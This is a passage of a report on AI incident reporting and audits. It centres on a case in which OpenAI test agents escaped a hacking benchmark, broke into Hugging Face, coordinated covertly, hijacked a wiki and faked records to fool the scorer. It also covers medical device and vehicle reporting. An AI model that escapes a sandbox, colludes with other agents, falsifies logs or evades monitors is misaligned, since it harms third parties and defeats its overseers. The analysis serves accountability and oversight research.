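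Version names can also be too coarse to show whether an audit covered the system that failed. If both the February audit and the incident report had said "version 4.2", readers could not have known that they described different builds. Even a build number may not be enough, because a provider can change the underlying model, the system prompt or the agent's permissions without issuing a new build. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a timestamped record of all such changes. An auditor should compare that record with the configuration in the audit report, and apply the audit's findings to the failed system only if the two match or somebody has tested the effect of the differences.

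## A worked case: OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers. The agents obtained some internal data and four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

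Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives the date when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
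| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI concerns agents' activity in its own network |
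| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same event |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing on the breach |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

By 28 July, Hugging Face had published 23 pages about the incident, while OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its first statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had called the more capable model "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to market, but one of the new bullet points described it as a prototype for internal use only. The dispute over EU law depends partly on that difference.

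### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The agents had been active over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weak.

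Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours. Any company that expects to investigate an AI incident with AI tools should test beforehand whether those tools will process the evidence.

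OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving, but it did not connect them to the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July had no apparent link to Hugging Face, but while investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was. It had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence.

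OpenAI's response to the warnings in May, June and early July was the more serious failure, because the company had detected something each time. On 27 June the on-call staff correctly identified the source of the activity and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they treated the loss of an internal service as a security fault. They took the service offline, repaired the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's maker, and OpenAI resumed testing two days later. The agents found another way out within a day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

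The response of 5 July addressed only the first cause, the flaw in the software, and not why the agents had been looking for flaws. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that repairing one vulnerability is no longer enough if a system can return to the same behaviour by another route.

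OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the new monitor knowing what to look for, and Küsters points out that recognising bad behaviour in a single record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of records. A fair test would also count the monitor's false alarms in an ordinary week.

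### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

At the hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach had caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the law's clause on models that deceive their developers could apply.

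KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is probably too broad. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. It adds that the reporting clause might still not apply, partly because there was no public account at the time of whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

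*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later reported that agents had done extensive research on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained commands or outputs that an agent had faked. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. A lawyer could argue that the scorer is one of the developer's controls, or that cheating on a test does not amount to subverting oversight. Arnold and Llerena consider the clause's condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet.

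A more practical problem is that a company could easily pass a 15-day deadline before it has the facts that decide whether an event is reportable. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. The investigators published their evidence of faked records 22 days after the deadline. By then, 16 days had passed since the state's official told legislators that the threshold was not met. OpenAI may have known about the faked records sooner.

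Herbosch and Bastians note that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the incident. Küsters argues that it probably had no duty to, because the AI Act's exemption for testing before release covers a research prototype regardless of how much trouble it causes. Herbosch and Bastians take the opposite view, which is compatible with the Commission's position on internal use.

GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the breach weakens the case for an exemption. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the model powered about 5% of the agents involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of these agents ran commands on a Hugging Face server and another copied rows from a private dataset to a public one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale during the tests, OpenAI would struggle to call the model's part in the breach pre-market research. OpenAI could reply that it was testing the model without the safeguards customers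 get, and that the research model did most of the damage. Even if the exemption does not apply, a lawyer would have to show that the breach caused one of the four harms that make an incident "serious".

OpenAI's notice did not settle the matter with the regulator. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Informing the office is also different from filing an incident report. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

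### Two investigations with different limits

OpenAI investigated the breach, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. OpenAI also invited two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. The three took no payment. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

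| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood Research's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July on |
| The agents' actions and reasoning | Covered | Covered |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Covered | Out of scope |
| Warnings in May | Covered | Out of scope |
| Safeguards and planned corrections | Covered | Out of scope |
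| The quality of OpenAI's response | Partly covered; an internal review continues | Out of scope |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could read the transcripts, including the models' full written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the service the agents used as a message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so.

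For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. They also tested how complete the evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. An auditor could use the same check on any set of records a company has selected.

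Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined mainly because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

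There is strong evidence that the test contributed to what happened. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in, so difficulty and working time may both have contributed.

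OpenAI also found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for cheating or for probing the systems around them, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. In a later experiment, it gave models the instructions and tools that customers' versions have, and attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. This suggests that the bare test setup was a cause and that the same behaviour is less likely in the product. The results are preliminary, and the outside investigators did not check them because safeguards were outside their scope.

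The two reports differ on points that matter for a new test. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their task was impossible. Hiding the answers better would address the first motive but not the second. OpenAI also writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts containing faked entries, though the statements may refer to different runs or different copies of the logs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not resolve the difference.

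Wijk and colleagues had so much evidence that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of it, although that model had taken part in the breach. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so the report may make those agents look more reasonable than they were.

No outsider has published an examination of the decisions OpenAI's staff made between May and July. Nathan Calvin of the policy organisation Encode AI told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remained an open question. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could cover the subjects Wijk and colleagues had to leave out.

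### The German wiki

In a second episode, unlike the first, outside researchers pieced together what had happened and published it before OpenAI said anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months, from May 2026, to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

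OpenAI's technical report, published ten days before that confirmation, describes agents leaving messages for one another from May onwards, but its account of the period before the breach does not mention the wiki. Hugging Face had a security team that could notice an intruder, while the wiki was an abandoned website that hardly anyone was watching. Its public pages still left a record that researchers could read without OpenAI's help.

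OpenAI later filed an incident report about the wiki with the European Commission. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's standard of reporting "without undue delay". Neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable damage, so none of the deadlines in the Code of Practice clearly applies. California's law did not cover the episode, according to Mission Local.

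The wiki episode therefore did less harm, yet it is the one for which the Commission has publicly confirmed a formal incident report. Whether an event is formally reported may depend as much on the company's willingness to file and the publicity the event has already received as on its severity. Counting formal reports would give an auditor a poor picture of which failures were the most serious.

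### Earlier tests and later corrections

Much of what went wrong in July had appeared separately in earlier evaluations. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report, published a few months before the breach, which found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* also documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against developers' or users' intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long hacking operations. ExploitGym's creators had warned about the impossible tasks.

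A reviewer who combined these findings could have predicted that some agents would try to cheat by hacking, but the scale of the cooperation would have been much harder to foresee. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

Tests done to inform a release decision can easily leave out a model that nobody plans to release, such as the research model. OpenAI's technical report cites no alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model would act against its developer's intentions) of this model from before July. OpenAI now promises in the report to run such evaluations on internal models too. The report does not compare the breach with GPT-5.6 Sol's pre-release results, so readers cannot tell from the report whether those tests failed to detect the behaviour or weren't designed to look for it.

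OpenAI revised its tests and controls. It blocked ExploitGym from running, shut down the research model and created an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure beyond its task. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. Such rules would have helped the on-call team on 27 June.

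It is less clear whether OpenAI also reopened an earlier risk assessment. On 28 July it promised to review the episode under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it classifies dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards a model needs. The technical report says that OpenAI's safety governance bodies reviewed the investigation and the corrections. It announces no change to the framework or to GPT-5.6 Sol's risk classification, and it describes the model as commercially available. An auditor assessing the model should ask for the record of the promised review and check whether OpenAI reconsidered the original release assessment or only examined the security of the test environment.

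## What medical devices and automated vehicles show

OpenAI largely decided what to tell regulators about the July breach. Makers of medical devices and automated vehicles have less choice, because US law requires them to report certain failures. Regulators can also order recalls, and researchers can study years of published reports. These two industries show how mandatory reporting works for products that contain AI, and whether anyone uses the reports when a product is next examined.

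### From a missed diagnosis to a recall

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that this route does not require a manufacturer to follow patients and show that the product works in clinical use. Much of that evidence therefore has to come after the product is sold.

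Suppose that software for reading brain scans misses a bleed and the patient is seriously injured. The hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days, and must also tell the FDA if the patient dies. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Doctors and patients may also report, but are not required to.

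Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The malfunction rule covers some near misses, which the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

The FDA can respond by questioning the company, inspecting it or warning users. It can also order a recall, but it rarely has to because manufacturers usually start one themselves. In device law, a software patch or a new warning in the instructions can count as a recall even if every device stays where it is.

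### What 943 reports contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well this system works for AI. They searched MAUDE for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports. Two products accounted for 594 of these (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. They also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their table the four most-reported types of device account for only 82%. On either figure, most AI devices have few reports or none.

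The two products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may be conscientious about reporting and the database does not show how often people use each device. Some of the glucose meter reports describe a customer's own mistake, such as using an expired cartridge. A remote heart monitor had only two reports, but both were about emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

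All 943 reports omit where the event happened, 32% omit the date and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 21.9% omit the date and 12.7% omit the occupation. Location matters for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

The labels can also mislead. MAUDE has three event types, and 91% of these reports are classed as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Nothing in either death report indicates that the device was involved. In one injury report, a heart analysis wrongly came back negative and the patient then needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. An auditor might still want to know about that case because the analyst helped produce the result, but the database has no field that separates human error from software error.

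### Wrong outputs that are not malfunctions

If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that one case doesn't show that the device malfunctioned. A perfectly accurate device would be "wrong" about one in five of the patients to whom it gave that figure. Babic and colleagues explain that the fault becomes visible only in a group. If the device gives the same 80% estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. But the reporting system works patient by patient, so this kind of failure is never reported.

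Even a clear error may not be reportable if it could not plausibly kill or seriously injure anyone. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may just ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer would normally think to file a report. Some outputs are correct but easy to misread. For example, a device may express risk as log odds, which most people have trouble converting into a probability. Doctors could then make frequent wrong diagnoses even though the software is working as designed.

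MAUDE has no category for gradual deterioration either. Babic and colleagues describe three forms of unreliability that they want manufacturers to report:

- Concept drift: the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes, for example when a hospital takes a tool tested on general admissions and uses it in intensive care.
- Covariate shift: the mix of patients changes, as when a glucose monitor trained on obese younger men is used by older men who are not obese.
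- Instability: similar patients get very different results. A skin cancer tool might react to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raise more false alarms for paler patients.

They propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in training data or conditions of use, and compare results between groups and between pairs of similar patients. This would give auditors evidence that individual reports cannot. It would depend on hospitals sending confirmed diagnoses back to the manufacturer, since nobody can calculate an error rate without them.

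### Early recalls and missing clinical studies

A recall is firmer evidence than a report, because somebody has accepted that the product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

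Many AI devices are new, so early recalls would be overrepresented in the data even if the risk of recall stayed constant as devices aged. Lee and colleagues also calculated survival figures, which allow for this. They found that 96.6% of devices were free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk was therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. The risk does seem to be higher early on, and testing before release might have caught some of these early failures.

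The study's other main result is that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. However, the analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use, and a product that sells widely has more chances to fail. The study also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, which could be a large omission for AI.

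*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with more uncertainty. Of 903 devices, 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After the researchers adjusted for other features, devices with missing information about studies had an estimated 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways, so neither study proves that better validation would have prevented the recalls.

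Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each device, and found no match in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search by name may have missed some matches. Still, it seems that companies often learn of defects in ways that create no public record, such as their own tests or complaints too minor to report. An auditor who reads only the public databases would find no background to about half of these recalls.

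### How auditors use complaint files

Companies still keep internal records of the minor complaints, and auditors can read them. This is the closest link between incidents and audits for any AI product.

Device manufacturers must run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for design, production, complaints and corrections. Since February 2026 the FDA has based its requirements on ISO 13485, the international standard that many other regulators already use. Manufacturers must record each complaint, assess whether it needs investigating, and write down their reasons if they decide not to investigate. The FDA's reporting rules also require them to record how they decided whether an event was reportable, even if they concluded that it wasn't. The EU AI Act's Article 73 and the three US state laws on frontier models contain no such requirement.

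FDA inspectors visit manufacturers on a schedule that depends on risk. Independent auditing organisations also examine quality systems, under a programme run by the regulators of the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan, and the FDA can accept their reports in place of a routine inspection. An auditor typically works through complaints like this:

1. Before the visit, look up the company's adverse-event reports and recalls.
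2. Ask for the full list of complaints since the last audit and compare it with those reports.
3. Choose a sample that favours serious outcomes, recurring faults and complaints the company decided not to report.
4. In each file, check the dates, the investigation and the reasons for the decision on reporting.
5. Follow some of the complaints through to the correction, and check that the company tested whether it worked and updated its risk analysis.

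Suppose the maker of the brain-scan software has closed 12 complaints about small missed bleeds as a "known limitation". The auditor notices that eight came from hospitals with the same brand of scanner, asks for the original validation data and finds no images from that scanner. The auditor has used the complaints to find a gap in the test that the company passed before release, even though each complaint may have been too minor to report by itself.

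Random sampling usually catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If a company has 400 complaints on file and wrongly decided not to report 40 of them, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of those 40. If it made that mistake only eight times, the chance falls to 47%. This is one reason to choose files by risk instead of at random.

Quality audits also test a company's procedures more than its algorithm. The auditor does not normally run the software on new patients, and if nobody complained about a fault, perhaps because doctors did not notice it, it will not appear in the complaint records the auditor samples. The FDA's new rules help a little, because they removed an exemption that had kept companies' internal audit reports out of routine inspections. An inspector who finds a problem can now see whether the company's own auditors had found it too, although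 some companies may respond by writing blander reports.

Complaints are less closely linked to the FDA's next clearance decision. A manufacturer can base a new application on an older device with a poor record. In nonbinding draft guidance from 2023, the FDA recommended choosing a comparison device without a design-related recall or an unresolved safety problem.

### Approving changes in advance

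Correcting an AI device often means retraining it, and a significant change can require a new clearance. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

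The brain-scan company's plan might allow it to retrain the software for new scanners as long as the software still detects 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test images. The eight complaints could then lead to a tested update within weeks. But if the test set contains no images from the problem scanner, the update could pass without fixing the fault. An auditor should check whether the company has added cases like those in the complaints. The plan also covers only changes the company foresaw, so fixing an unexpected problem may still require a new application.

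The FDA has been slower to decide how manufacturers should measure performance in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how companies and hospitals do this for AI devices, how they detect deterioration, and what should trigger a response. The answers could supply the group-level evidence that Babic and colleagues found missing from MAUDE, but the request imposed no new requirements.

### What US crash reports contain

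In the US, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and regulators do not approve the vehicles before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes if a defect appears. Reports of problems after sale therefore matter even more for cars than for medical devices.

Since 2021 NHTSA has required a list of named companies to report crashes that involve two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. "Level 2" driver assistance controls steering and speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the current requirements since 16 June 2025:

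| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died, went to hospital for treatment, or was hit while walking or cycling; or an air bag deployed | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle had to be towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage of probably more than $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
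| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |
| A near miss without any impact | No report | No report |

These triggers require little judgement, since an air bag has either deployed or not. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the account. So NHTSA gets its information early, but some of it will be incomplete or wrong.

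The 2025 amendment eased reporting by abolishing a one-day deadline for the worst crashes, adding the $1,000 threshold and ending the duty to file a monthly report when there was nothing to report. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version drops some crashes and does little about companies that underreport. NHTSA responded to similar criticism in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It considers minor collisions less likely to reveal defects and thinks that reporting near misses would add too much work. It rejected independent verification because the delay would make it lose fresh evidence, and it already compares the reports with police records, complaints and news coverage.

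NHTSA expects about 9,600 submissions a year from 110 companies, each taking roughly two hours. Its staff identify crashes that need closer examination, open an investigation and demand more data. A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and recall the vehicles, which for automated driving often means a software update. In May 2024, for example, NHTSA began investigating collisions between Waymo's driverless cars and objects such as gates and chains. Waymo changed the software later that year and in May 2025 filed a recall covering about 1,200 vehicles.

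### Crashes without miles

The companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so failure rates cannot be calculated from crash counts alone, just as they cannot be from entries in the public incident databases. A company with four times as many crashes as a rival has a lower crash rate if its cars drove ten times as far.

Differences in monitoring distort the figures further. NHTSA's crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A company with better monitoring can therefore appear to have a more dangerous product. This affects Level 2 systems most, because private owners usually drive those cars, while automated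 driving systems tend to record crashes in detail.

Several people who commented on the order in 2026 asked for more data, but NHTSA decided against requiring companies to report mileage. This is reasonable for NHTSA, because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects rather than to compare companies, and it can demand mileage during an investigation. An independent auditor cannot demand data, and would have to rely on mileage that the company volunteers or that a state such as California requires it to report.

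The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In May 2026, the agency asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years without further changes.

There is currently no routine federal audit that could use the crash reports, though this may change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is responding to automated vehicle mishaps by developing requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary scheme the agency has proposed, in which applicants would submit independent assessments of their safety processes.

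### Cruise leaves out the worst part of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

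Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required, but did not mention the dragging in that report or in the follow-up due after ten days. Cruise also met regulators on 3 October and tried to show them a video. According to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, a poor internet connection interrupted the video and Cruise's staff did not point out what it showed. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by that afternoon.

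California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department asked for the full footage, and on 24 October suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay in place after a similar crash.

The fines came much later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. The fines were small for a company of that size. Losing its permits within weeks did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run a driverless service in San Francisco.

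Cruise's first report would have been seriously misleading even if every statement in it were accurate. A reviewer could discover this only by comparing the report with the video or the car's records. Auditors of other AI products should likewise request the underlying logs for a few incident reports and check whether anything important happened after the point where each report ends.

Such an omission would be no easier to spot under the current order. A company must update its report when it receives materially new information, but Cruise already knew about the dragging. The written narrative is also one of three items that a company can ask NHTSA to keep from the public. Penalties can be much larger than the one Cruise paid, at up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

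NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report regularly on the size of its fleet, the miles it drove and its software changes. These reports gave NHTSA some of the information that the order lacks. In effect, one badly reported crash led to closer supervision of the whole company, which is the purpose of an event-triggered review.

### Safety audits and reports from the road under UN and EU rules

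International rules combine the two parts that US vehicle law keeps separate. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two texts on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and EU members. The other is a "global technical regulation" for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group must still write the global regulation into its own law.

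According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the automated driving system, and must monitor and report the driving system's performance after release. A safety management system is the set of assigned responsibilities and procedures a company uses to find and control hazards. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft of the global text, which provides for periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

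The manufacturer must also make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a product that meets endless different situations, but it makes reports from the road more important. If the safety case depends on the car recognising a person lying beneath it, a single crash like Cruise's is enough to show that this assumption needs to be reviewed.

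The regulation for countries that require prior approval is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and gave governments six months to object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

The EU already has a similar arrangement for fully automated vehicles. Under a 2022 regulation, the authority that approves a vehicle type also audits the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer must then report safety-critical events to that authority and send it periodic reports on how the vehicles perform. The auditor therefore gets the incident reports without having to persuade the manufacturer to share them.

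It is not yet clear whether authorities will make good use of this, as few fully automated vehicles have been in service in Europe. The rules are also still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records two sets of proposals from the European Commission. In April 2026 the Commission proposed clearer guidance on the link between reporting an event, analysing it and updating the system. In October it suggested amendments for a second phase, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and more consistent audits of safety management systems. Fleet-wide failure is a familiar risk for other AI products too, since one faulty update can reach every user at once.

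### What other AI products could copy

Identifying the affected versions would be the easiest practice for AI providers to copy. A recall notice for a car or a medical device identifies the affected products, so an auditor can tell whether an earlier examination covered them. An AI provider could do the same if it kept the timestamped record of changes that Sidhu and colleagues recommend and shared it with the companies that use its product. People who read the incident reports also need to see the version. NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep their driving software's version confidential, which prevents outsiders from comparing crashes before and after an update.

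Complaint files would also work well for AI products. Most AI companies already receive complaints through support desks and feedback buttons. They lack a duty to assess each serious complaint and record the reason if they don't report it, and an auditor with the right to choose which files to read. Providers with millions of users could not investigate every thumbs-down, so they would need software to group similar complaints, and the auditor would have to test whether the grouping hid anything serious.

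Recalls can be faster for AI that runs on the provider's own computers. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, whereas a carmaker may wait months for owners to visit a garage. But a recall creates a public record of the defect, the affected products and the remedy. A provider that quietly replaces a model leaves no such record, and the next auditor may never learn that there was a fault. Regulators may not always need new powers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators could often act on the dangers identified through incident reports.

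Other features of these systems depend on the product. Crash reporting works because a crash is a physical event that a company can recognise without deciding who was at fault. A chatbot's bad advice or a biased hiring decision is harder to recognise because no physical event, such as an air bag deploying, marks it. Medical device reporting already seems to work less well when the harm is less obvious, since Babic and colleagues found its categories least useful for errors in prediction. Some AI agents do cause events that are easy to recognise, such as a payment to an unapproved supplier or a deleted database, so reporting duties could start with those.

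Regulators of medical devices and vehicles can also usually identify one accountable manufacturer. An AI product may combine a model from one company, an application from another and instructions from a third. NHTSA's order partly addresses this problem for cars whose parts come from several companies. Each company remains responsible for making sure that one of them reports the crash, and any company with materially different information must file its own report. The companies behind an AI product could share a reporting duty in the same way, but only if they know about one another.

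## Why audits before release rarely use incident data

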